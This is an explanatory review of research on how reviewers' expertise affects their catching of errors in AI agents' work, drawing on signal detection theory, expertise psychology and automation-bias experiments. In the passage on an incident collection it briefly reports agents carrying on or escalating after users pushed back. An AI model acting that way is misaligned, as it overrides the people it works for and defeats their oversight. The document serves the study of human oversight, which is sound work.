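# How reviewer expertise determines which AI agent errors get caught

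## What it takes to catch an error in delegated work, and how catching is measured

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task of many steps, using tools such as code or web search, and returns a finished result. A reviewer must then accept, correct or reject that result. Research on human oversight of AI studies how well reviewers do this and why some do it better than others. Much depends on what the reviewer knows. Here, an expert is someone who knows a lot about the task under review, and a novice is someone who knows little about it, whatever their job titles. A senior lawyer who reviews a statistical analysis, for example, is usually a novice.

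*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an ordinary case in which an agent at a research hub compiles a dossier on each scholar, with a publication list, eight other sections and summaries of what the research has led to. Two staff members who run the hub's impact reporting then review the dossier in a workbook that shows each finding, its source and the agent's reasoning, and they decide whether they would use it. They check that the agent has matched the right author, because a list of real publications is useless if they belong to a namesake. They do not check the publications one by one, because the agent pulls those straight from bibliographic databases.

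### From noticing to acting

To catch the namesake, a reviewer has to notice that something is off (a cardiologist with papers on soil chemistry, say), diagnose what went wrong, judge that it matters, and act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight similarly into monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They also distinguish detecting a cue from interpreting it, and point out that people need authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and that an intervention must still be possible at that moment.

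A reviewer can fail at any of these steps. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of these failures. In the study, 36 people who knew at least basic Python built small functions with a coding agent. The researchers planted an error in the agent's code in a third of the tasks, so that they would know what there was to find. The supplied tests did not expose these errors. One task asked for a running total of a member's charges, and the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

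Participants fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 tasks. The 43 misses break down like this:

| Where the reviewer stopped | Misses |
|---|---|
| Ran only the mandatory tests | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way, such as asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a real risk in the requirements, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the error and did not recognise it | 5 |
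| Recognised the error and failed to fix it | 4 |

Most failures were failures to notice the error, mostly because participants did not look in the right place, although nearly all of them checked something. The last two rows also matter, because in nine of the 35 tasks where a participant's own targeted checks had produced the revealing evidence, the error survived anyway. The table does not cover whether participants judged an error to matter, but the interviews touch on it. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not seem worth much effort.

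A reviewer can notice an error without being able to diagnose it. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), participants in three trials with the cooking game Overcooked saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first mistake. The agent had kept going after it, and they had expected it to correct itself. Such a reviewer may still be useful if someone or something else can diagnose the fault. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a human noticed that measurement positions stayed on a 0.05 mm grid although the configured minimum step was 0.01 mm, and an agent then corrected the underlying code. The agents in that team often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the human checked whether the outputs made physical sense.

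Reviewers can also fail to stop an error for reasons outside their control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 cases of failure between people and agents. In 60 of them, the problem was visible but nobody had a real chance to stop it. In 42, someone tried to intervene and failed, most often because the agent carried on or escalated after the user had pushed back. In 152 cases the error went undetected, and in 114 of those it was in a delivered output that looked correct. The figure of 152 is probably an undercount, since an error that nobody ever discovers cannot be included in a collection of incidents.

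### Three things that go by the name of expertise

An "experienced" reviewer may know the task, have used AI tools a lot, or have practice at checking, and having one kind of experience doesn't guarantee the others. In the Python study, people who rated themselves beginners fixed 16.7% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%. People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI agents were no more thorough or successful than people who rarely did. With only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the contrast between programming skill and experience with agents still deserves attention because both measures come from the same people on the same tasks.

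Practice at checking is harder to isolate. Dissanayake and colleagues ran two rounds of tasks and showed participants their results in between. The share of hidden errors fixed rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though participants' Python skills could not have improved much within one session. Participants did not check more often in the second round (about 91% of tasks, against 92% in the first), but they recognised the error in 54.3% of tasks, up from 30.6%. This looks like people learning to check, but it could also be suspicion, since one participant said that failing a task had suggested "a trap in the questions". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) makes a related distinction between domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, and oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures.

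### Where the error sits

What a reviewer needs also depends on where the mistake has left a trace.

A stated error is visible in the result itself. For example, a biology lesson might place DNA replication in prophase I of meiosis, when it actually happens earlier, in interphase. To catch this error, a reviewer only has to know when replication happens and doesn't need to open or rerun anything.

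In a claim–evidence mismatch, the claim looks sound until someone compares it with the data, source or output behind it. In a travel-planning example from *When Should Users Check?*, the agent's activity list gave July 4th as the start date, but its own screenshot showed July 9th selected. A patient reviewer would catch this error without special knowledge.

A method error is a flaw in how the agent did the work that makes the result invalid even though each step ran correctly. In the case of the namesake's publication list, the search worked and the records are genuine, but they belong to someone else with the same name. A result that looks complete is weak evidence that the method was valid. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals took the same data-science hiring assessment with the same agent, and those who delegated more completed more of it but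 were also more likely to produce invalid solutions.

An overall score for "catching errors" therefore depends heavily on which errors the test includes. Even among the six short Python tasks, the share of hidden errors that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

### Catch rates and false alarms

Reviewers' confidence is not enough to establish whether they caught an error. In the Python study, reviewers rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people using a new interface for checking agents' work found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully.

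The obvious alternative is the catch rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer flags, but on its own it doesn't show how well the reviewer can tell errors from correct work. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems pooled together caught 93. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the better systems may have been better at recognizing errors or may just have flagged more passages. Adding a system to the pool can never reduce the catch rate or the number of false positives. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, makes the same point with a memory test. Someone who is shown 25 faces from an earlier list and answers "yes" every time scores 100%, even if they remember none of the faces.

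The missing number is the false alarm rate, the share of correct items that the reviewer wrongly flags. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, combines the two rates. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to the oversight of AI. The theory assumes that each item gives the reviewer some impression, weak or strong, that something is wrong. Wrong items give a stronger impression on average, but some correct items give a stronger impression than some wrong ones, so the reviewer needs a threshold and flags any item whose impression exceeds it.

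Two quantities then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from wrong items and the average impression from correct ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. With H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

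The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. It gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that proportion of the curve lies. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the reviewer cannot tell wrong from right. A positive c means reluctance to object, and a negative c means readiness to. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses that reading, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note.)

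Wixted compares two people whose results apply readily to reviewing. Person A flags 84% of the items that deserve a flag and 16% of those that do not. Person B flags 98% and 50%. A has the higher percentage correct, 84% to 74%, but d′ is about 2 for both, so they are about equally good at telling the two kinds of items apart. B's c of about −1 reflects a tendency to flag items on little evidence, which leads B to flag half the sound work.

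The right remedy for a poor catch rate depends on whether reviewers have lost sensitivity or changed their criterion. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov the usual cause is a change in criterion. Remedies for that would fail if the inspectors had lost sensitivity. The improvement between rounds in the Python study is ambiguous in the same way. People fixed faulty code more often, but the fix rate doesn't show how much of this came from getting better at telling faulty code from sound code and how much came from starting to distrust all the code.

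### A worked example

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) report both rates in *EduPanel*. Their system is an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on dimensions such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on ten dimensions without seeing the judge's output. They then saw the judge's score and reasoning for each item, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own score. For 26 items, the researchers had replaced the judge's score with one at least two points away. Another 80 items, where the judge's score was right or off by no more than a point, served as the correct items. Participants knew that the judge could be wrong, but not that the researchers had changed any of its scores.

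Counting an agreement rating of 1 or 2 as an objection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct items. Since z(0.44) is about −0.15 and z(0.10) about −1.28:

d′ = −0.15 − (−1.28) = 1.13

c = −½(−0.15 − 1.28) ≈ 0.72

So the experts could tell bad scores from good ones moderately well and were reluctant to object. Some of the reluctance may be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. The reluctance was not obviously a mistake, though. With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion (c = 0), the experts would have caught about 71% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to about 29% of the correct items. Over the study's 312 ratings of planted errors and 960 ratings of correct items, that means roughly 223 catches and 275 false alarms, compared with about 137 and 96 at the actual rates. Which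 is better depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a needless objection.

These figures are approximate. The formula for d′ assumes that both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and the calculation pools twelve people, which Stanislaw and Todorov advise only when people have similar sensitivity and bias. Still, a d′ of 1.13 implies that a randomly chosen planted error should get lower agreement than a randomly chosen correct item about 79% of the time, which is close to the 77% that Dong and colleagues get from the full range of ratings. Sensitivity was higher for larger errors. People caught 29% of scores that were two points off and 55% of scores that were four points off, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7 and 1.4 respectively at the same false alarm rate.

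The experts revised their own scores in only 21% of ratings on planted errors and 17% on correct items, and Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad output without acting on it. This is weak evidence of a gap between noticing and acting. The experts had already scored each video themselves, so someone who spotted a bad AI score may have been right to leave their own unchanged. The four Python tasks in which participants recognised the error but failed to fix it are a clearer example, although four tasks is a very small sample.

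The 44% also applies only to errors that the video itself could expose, because the researchers had screened out any that required outside knowledge of the subject. The misplaced DNA replication, an unplanted error in one of these videos, suggests what happens when that knowledge is needed. The AI judge flagged it, but in the blind round all twelve experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one had commented that they lacked the domain knowledge to judge.

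## How experts recognise that something is wrong

A biologist would probably have noticed, without setting out to check, that the lesson was wrong to put DNA replication in prophase I. The twelve teachers who accepted the lesson had read the same text. Psychologists usually explain this kind of difference by pattern recognition.

People who do a task many times, and find out how each attempt went, learn its recurring patterns. When a new case resembles one of these patterns, they recall the pattern quickly and with little effort, and expect the rest of the case to fit it. Any part that doesn't fit draws their attention. At this point they only suspect a fault, and they need slower reasoning to work out what it is, or whether there is one.

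An accountant reviewing a shop's annual figures might see that sales are up 30% while the cost of goods sold is flat. She has seen the two rise together in many shops, so the flat figure stands out to her, whereas a novice sees two numbers that are each plausible on their own. She starts asking why only after she notices the mismatch. Perhaps someone left out some purchases or booked next year's sales early, or perhaps the shop found a cheaper supplier and nothing is wrong.

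No single experiment covers this whole process. The classic studies each examined part of it, and participants in the chess and physics studies did not have to find errors, so applying these findings to reviewing is partly inference.

### Stored patterns

The idea comes largely from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players, but better ones, and that they can rebuild a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the memory test with a master, a strong club player and a beginner. For positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master put about 16 pieces back correctly at the first attempt, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master's advantage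 disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

Chase and Simon proposed that the master saw the board in chunks, rather than simply having a better memory. A chunk is a familiar pattern that a person stores and recognises as one unit. If short-term memory holds about five items, and each item is a group of four or five pieces that often occur together, a player can remember 20 pieces or more. The timing of the players' moves fitted this idea, because they put pieces back in quick bursts separated by longer pauses. Chase and Simon treated a pause of two seconds or more as the boundary between chunks.

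The master in the study came close to describing error detection when he said afterwards that positions that looked "unreasonable" had troubled him. Some of the positions did come from games between weaker players. His recall rose from 62% to 81% of pieces when the researchers switched to calmer positions from master games. The other two players also recalled more, so his remark is suggestive at most.

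Chase and Simon tested only three players, and other experiments contradict part of their result. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, collected 13 experiments that had used random positions. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was Chase and Simon's own. The advantage is small: a player rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which ranks chess players, recalls about five more pieces from a real position but only about one more from a random one. Gobet and Simon think that a few familiar patterns turn up by chance even in random positions, and that a master is more likely to spot them because he or she knows far more patterns. Their computer simulations, which stored chunks from real games, gave the same result.

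### What the patterns lead an expert to expect

Recognising that an analysis rests on the wrong assumption takes more than the ability to recognise a group of chess pieces. A reviewer needs a schema, which is an organised body of knowledge about how things of a particular kind normally go.

Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981), in *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, studied schemas by asking eight advanced PhD students (the experts) and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics (the novices) to sort problems. Each person sorted 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without solving any. Experts and novices made about the same number of groups, but the novices grouped problems by surface features, such as inclined planes or rotating objects, while the experts grouped them by the law that solves them, such as conservation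 of energy. The experts also took longer, at 45 seconds per problem against 30. This suggests that expert recognition isn't always faster, and that identifying the underlying principle may take more processing than noticing surface features.

A follow-up used problems in which the objects and the governing law varied independently. One novice filed two problems under "conservation of energy" because their wording was about energy, although solving them required conservation of momentum. This student would probably miss the same method error when reviewing a worked solution, because the problem and the solution would both mention energy and the student would have no expectation for the error to violate.

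However, the two groups differ less sharply than this contrast suggests. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, gave a similar task to 403 introductory students. In the class that used calculus, 73% made a category for energy principles, which none of the eight original novices had done, and 18% made one for inclined planes, compared with half of the original eight. Most of the original problems are lost, so the comparison is only approximate. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016), a fuller study by the same researchers, added 21 graduate students and seven professors. The graduate students' performance overlapped heavily with that of the calculus class, and the professors did much better than both. So some beginners already see the principles, and some people whom Chi and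 colleagues would have counted as experts often don't. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, also found that experts judged mostly by underlying structure but did worse when surface similarities interfered.

In a small study by Chi and colleagues, two physicists and two novices thought aloud while reading physics problems. One physicist named her first candidate principle after reading, on average, a fifth of the problem. When she read that a block is dropped from a height, she thought of conservation of energy, then read on to check whether there were clear before and after states and whether anything, such as friction, took energy out of the system. A novice with the same problem thought of a formula for gravity and a formula for springs, noticed that both contained a force, and set them equal, which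 ignores the speed the block has picked up by the time it lands.

The physicist's questions concerned things that the problem did not state outright. Yet when other experts and novices circled the words they used to judge how hard a problem would be, they mostly circled the same ones. The experts inferred more from those words, including what ought to be absent. This probably matters a lot for review, because an omission leaves nothing on the page to look at, and reviewers can notice it only if they expected something to be there.

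Programmers seem to read in a similar way. *From Tokens to Structure* (Su, Brasser and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier eye-tracking research and reports a consistent finding that experts read code less linearly than novices, who tend to go line by line. Experts jump between regions, following the order in which the program will run and their current hypothesis. They also pay more attention to the line that declares what a function takes and returns than to the function's body.

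Other eye measures are less clear. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2024) describes a study of 207 programmers in which novices' eyes stopped more often and rested longer, which suggests greater effort. But Su and colleagues cite work on code reuse in which experts' eyes stopped more often, as well as studies in which eye movements differed but accuracy did not. Non-linear reading is therefore a sign that someone is working from expectations, but only weak evidence that they will find the bug.

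### What a glance can tell

Radiology is a more direct test because a radiologist's task is to find something wrong. If stored patterns produce fast expectations, experienced radiologists should sense a problem before they have had time to search for one.

Radiologists can spot abnormalities at a glance far more accurately than by guessing, but not nearly accurately enough for a diagnosis. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for 200 milliseconds. According to *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* (Bilalić, Grottenthaler and colleagues, 2022), the radiologists noticed more than 70% of the abnormalities, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1. Together, these figures imply that they also raised false alarms on roughly a third of the normal images.

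How well experts spot a fault at a glance depends heavily on how obvious it is. *Lung lesions*, an experiment on viewing time, reports the catch rates for lung cancers at a fixed false alarm rate of 20%. The d′ values here come from applying the earlier formula to those rates.

| Cancers | Caught in 0.25 seconds | d′ | Caught with unlimited time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 70% | 1.4 | 98% | 2.9 |
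| Subtle | 30% | 0.3 | 74% | 1.5 |

First impressions helped readers very little in detecting subtle cancers, and most of the detection came from looking longer. Readers still missed about a quarter of these cancers with unlimited time.

Karla Evans and colleagues found that radiologists can notice that a mammogram is abnormal without being able to diagnose it. After seeing an image for half a second or less, they could tell abnormal cases from normal ones at better than chance, but often could not point to where the abnormality was. They could do this even when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, or an image taken before any cancer was visible. They were responding to some property of the whole image rather than to a lesion they had spotted.

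Recognising that something is wrong clearly requires training, and extra time helps only people who know what a normal image looks like. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, untrained people performed at chance whether they looked for half a second or for as long as they liked.

A radiologist's first impression of a mammogram is not reliable enough to use alone. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023) had 39 experienced readers rate the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, seeing each image for half a second each time. Only 13 readers agreed with their own earlier ratings well enough to reach 0.6, a common minimum for research, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between different readers was 0.31. The images were hard ones (every visible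 cancer had been missed by one of the two radiologists who originally read the mammogram), so easier images might have given steadier impressions. Gandomkar and colleagues still advise readers to keep searching when nothing feels wrong, because the absence of a suspicion does not reliably indicate a normal case.

### From a suspicion to a fault

Once something looks off, the reviewer needs ideas about what could have caused it. Robert Libby and David Frederick studied this step in *Experience and the Ability to Explain Audit Findings* (1990). They gave auditors with different amounts of experience an audit finding and asked which errors in the accounts might explain it. The more experienced auditors named more plausible errors, and their ideas better reflected how often each error occurs.

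Knowing how often each error occurs saves a lot of work. Suppose ten errors could explain the shop's flat costs, and two of them account for half of all real cases. An auditor who knows which two will often finish after a couple of checks, while someone with only an unordered list of the ten may run out of time or patience first. The Python programmers who tested for the wrong risk had a similar problem.

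Knowing how accounts usually go wrong is separate from knowing how they ought to look. Someone could learn accounting thoroughly from correct examples and still have little idea of the usual errors. This knowledge is also about the errors that companies and their bookkeepers make, and it may or may not carry over to the mistakes of AI agents.

### Knowing the answer and missing the error

People often fail to notice when a text contradicts a fact they know. For example, many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion.

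In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (2017), Allison Cantor and Elizabeth Marsh tested whether expertise helps people notice false details in questions. They gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields, some containing a false detail, and told them to watch for errors. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil, when they were actually searching for gold. The students fell for fewer false details in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. But they still fell for some, even when the wrong words were bold and underlined, so they can hardly have skipped over them.

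Cantor and Marsh's explanation is that people usually judge whether a sentence roughly fits what they know, which is quick and usually works, rather than looking up each detail in memory. Moses fits a question about the Old Testament well enough, and oil is a reasonable thing to look for in the American West. Experts who rely on noticing departures from an expected pattern can therefore miss an error that belongs to the right general category, because the departure may be too small to register. Expectations can also cause misses more directly, by making an expert see what ought to be there.

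The result means that quizzing reviewers on the facts later would be a poor way to find out whether they had checked the work, because they could pass the quiz and still have missed the error when reading.

### When to trust the feeling

An expert's sense that something is wrong is therefore sometimes very informative and sometimes close to noise, and it may feel much the same in both cases. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out how to tell the difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career on the errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were often excellent, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition.

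Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions. Long-range political forecasting fails the first, because there may be no stable pattern to learn, however long someone practises. Kahneman and Klein add that a person's confidence is not a reliable sign that the conditions hold.

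Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the disease himself and made his predictions come true.

The two conditions have to be applied to each kind of judgement separately, because a profession may meet them for some tasks and not for others. Kahneman and Klein mention auditors, who may judge hard data such as unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud much less well. Reading mammograms only partly meets the conditions. The images are regular enough that a half-second look gives some information, but feedback on a miss is slow. In Gandomkar and colleagues' collection, the next round of screening came 21 to 29 months after the first, so a radiologist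 who overlooked an early sign might not find out for two years, if at all.

Reviewers often lack the feedback they need to meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition for trusting intuition, which is an adequate opportunity to learn from experience. A reviewer who objects to something usually finds out whether the objection was right, because somebody looks into it, but a reviewer who accepts work with a hidden error often never hears about it. Someone could review reports for ten years and get plenty of feedback on their false alarms but very little on their misses. By Kahneman and Klein's test, that person's sense that something is wrong might deserve a good deal of trust, and their sense that everything is fine much less.

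### Where the advantage shrinks

If experts find errors because familiar structure gives them expectations, then removing that structure should remove much of their advantage, even if their general ability and knowledge of the facts stay the same. Results from shuffled chess positions fit this prediction, and so do results from other fields. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) combined studies in which people tried to recall scrambled material, such as musical notes in random order or lines of a computer program out of sequence. Experts beat novices in 49 of 55 experiments, but the average correlation between expertise and recall was a moderate 0.41, and about 0.29 after correcting for weak results that may have gone unpublished. The correlation for programming was 0.36. Experts evidently still get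 some advantage from recognising small familiar fragments, but lose the advantage that depends on how the whole is arranged.

Bilalić and colleagues tested whether the prediction holds for finding faults. They showed chest X-rays for 200 or 500 milliseconds to 18 final-year medical students and to 16 radiologists who had each examined more than 10,000 chest X-rays. Half of the images were upside down, which keeps every detail but makes the arrangement unfamiliar. The students did no better than chance with either orientation. The radiologists did clearly better with upright images than with inverted ones, though they were above chance on both. The extra 300 milliseconds helped them only when the image was upright, presumably because they could use a first impression to decide where to look next.

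In a second experiment, participants judged only whether a spot marked in advance contained a nodule, a small round growth. Turning the image upside down made no difference to this task. The radiologists still did better than the students, but their lead in d′ fell from about 1 to about 0.6. Some of this drop may have occurred because nodules are easy to recognise and the students had learned about them, whereas the first task was too hard for the students to show what skill they had. Still, the drop is roughly what one would expect if much of the experts' advantage comes from seeing how the parts of an image relate to each other.

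By the same reasoning, expertise should help least with an error that doesn't conflict with anything else the expert knows. An experienced analyst will question a supermarket chain's reported profit margin of 40%, because supermarkets don't earn margins that high. But if the true margin is 2.1% and the report gives 2.7%, knowing about supermarkets helps little, and a novice who checks the figure against the company's accounts will do better than an expert who doesn't.

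## How experience changes the response to wrong AI advice

The radiologists who glanced at X-rays were given no suggested answer, but a person who reviews AI work sees the AI's answer from the start and may go along with it even when their own knowledge supports a different one. To test whether experience protects people from this automation bias, researchers have given the same wrong suggestions to people with different amounts of experience and compared their accuracy.

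Less experienced people usually do worse when AI gives them wrong advice, often much worse. How much of this comes from expertise is hard to tell, partly because some studies lack a good baseline and "experience" can mean either years in a profession or knowledge of the case at hand. The experiments in this section are all from medicine and use one suggestion about one case, which is easier to check than an agent's finished work.

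### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

An early estimate comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

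| Readers | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were correct. With wrong suggestions, the very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, that it was surprising that highly experienced radiologists were affected at all. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that the inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings.

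These figures probably overstate the harm, because they compare wrong advice with right advice, and right advice presumably made readers more accurate than they would have been alone. Suppose a very experienced reader gets 65% of mammograms right unaided, 82% with correct suggestions and 45% with wrong ones. Wrong advice then lowers her accuracy by 20 points, not 37. The figures also don't distinguish resistance to the AI from ordinary skill, since a better reader would get more of those 12 mammograms right without any AI.

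Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) dealt with both problems in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. They had each reader judge the same scans with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans. Three were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists. In half the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm.

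Without the AI, the three groups were about equally good at dismissing these structures. The residents rated 63.3% of them "certainly not" an aneurysm, the radiologists 60.0% and the neuroradiologists 63.3%. When the AI falsely marked the structures, the figure fell to 23.3% for the residents and 46.7% for the radiologists, but stayed at 63.3% for the neuroradiologists. The residents also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these structures, up from nine without the AI. Because the groups did about equally well without the AI, greater skill at judging these structures can't explain the difference. The neuroradiologists seem to have responded differently to the AI itself, although this is far from certain with three people in each group.

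Most of the ratings that rose had started at "certainly not", so most of the increases were not in cases the readers had rated as doubtful. Some readers may have had no firm view, because they had never looked closely at that spot. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents who changed a rating after seeing AI output gave two main reasons about equally often. One was that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. The other, which is the only one that is clearly deference, was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

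Following the AI also helped the residents, who caught 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI. But Kim and colleagues chose scans to include the AI's false alarms, not aneurysms it had missed, so the study provides little evidence about how experience affects the response to a missed aneurysm. Many of the readers assumed the software would miss very little and weren't worried about it. Two said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so experience may help someone recognise a false finding without changing what they do about it.

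*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Atman, Uludag and colleagues, 2026) found a sharp contrast between radiology residents only a few years apart in training. The 20 residents, ten in their first three years and ten in their last two, had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. They read 15 invented cases, written as text reports, and chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening. Each case included an AI estimate of cancer risk, and each resident saw either a correct or a wrong version of it.

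The early residents chose correctly in 77.3% of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. The advanced residents chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively. The early residents' accuracy fell most, from 92% to 48%, on malignant cases where the AI understated the risk.

Residents also rated their confidence in each estimate from 1 to 5. The advanced group's median rating was 5 for correct estimates and 1 for wrong ones, so these residents could tell the two apart very well. The early group's medians were 4 and 3, so they evidently found the wrong estimates somewhat less believable, but often not enough to overrule them.

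The errors were fairly easy for the advanced residents to catch, though. The wrong estimates differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points, and because the cases were text, nobody had to spot anything in an image. Someone who knows how radiologists describe a malignant lump will notice when the AI gives a very low risk for a report that describes one. Both groups might well have missed an estimate that was off by ten points.

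### What an explanation does to a lay person

The largest of these experiments also included people with no medical training and tested whether it matters how the AI explains itself. For *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues recruited 623 lay people, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students.

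After a short tutorial on the warning signs of skin cancer, the lay people each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a language model's written explanation. The language model had no part in the diagnosis, and the researchers simply gave it the prediction, right or wrong, and told it to explain it.

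This is how lay people's accuracy changed from their unaided answers, in percentage points:

| What the AI showed | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation in words | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This would happen if explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI without making them better at telling good predictions from bad ones. In signal detection terms, their criterion would change but their sensitivity would not. Some of the differences between rows could be chance, but the gap between results with right and wrong advice was 11.3 points wider for explanations in words than for bare predictions, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03).

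Overall, explanations in words still raised lay people's accuracy the most, by 7.7 points against 4.8 for the bare prediction, because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with a bare prediction, an explanation in words raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects held steady, explanations would lead to higher accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. They are therefore probably better for a lay person who just wants the best answer, but worse for anyone relying on lay people to catch the AI's errors.

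One example shows why the misleading explanations were hard to resist. The AI had called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the language model's explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. That was a fair description, and asymmetry is a real warning sign. The explanations more often applied a real criterion to a feature that was only partly there, and rarely invented a feature. A person has to have seen many harmless asymmetrical moles to know that such asymmetry is weak evidence of melanoma.

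### Testing an explanation or building on it

The physicians instead entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, drawn from 34 skin conditions. Wrong AI predictions made almost no difference to their accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with them. The physicians gained most from a prediction alone and least from one explained in words, although that difference could be due to chance.

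Xu and colleagues think the two groups used explanations for different purposes. Xu says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against their training, while a non-expert uses the same explanation to form an opinion. A lay person who reads that a mole has an irregular border may look again, see the border as irregular, and take the picture as confirming the explanation. A physician who already thinks a rash is eczema can ask whether the features in the explanation would also occur in eczema. Similarly, the physicists in the earlier study thought of a principle first and then read on to see whether it applied.

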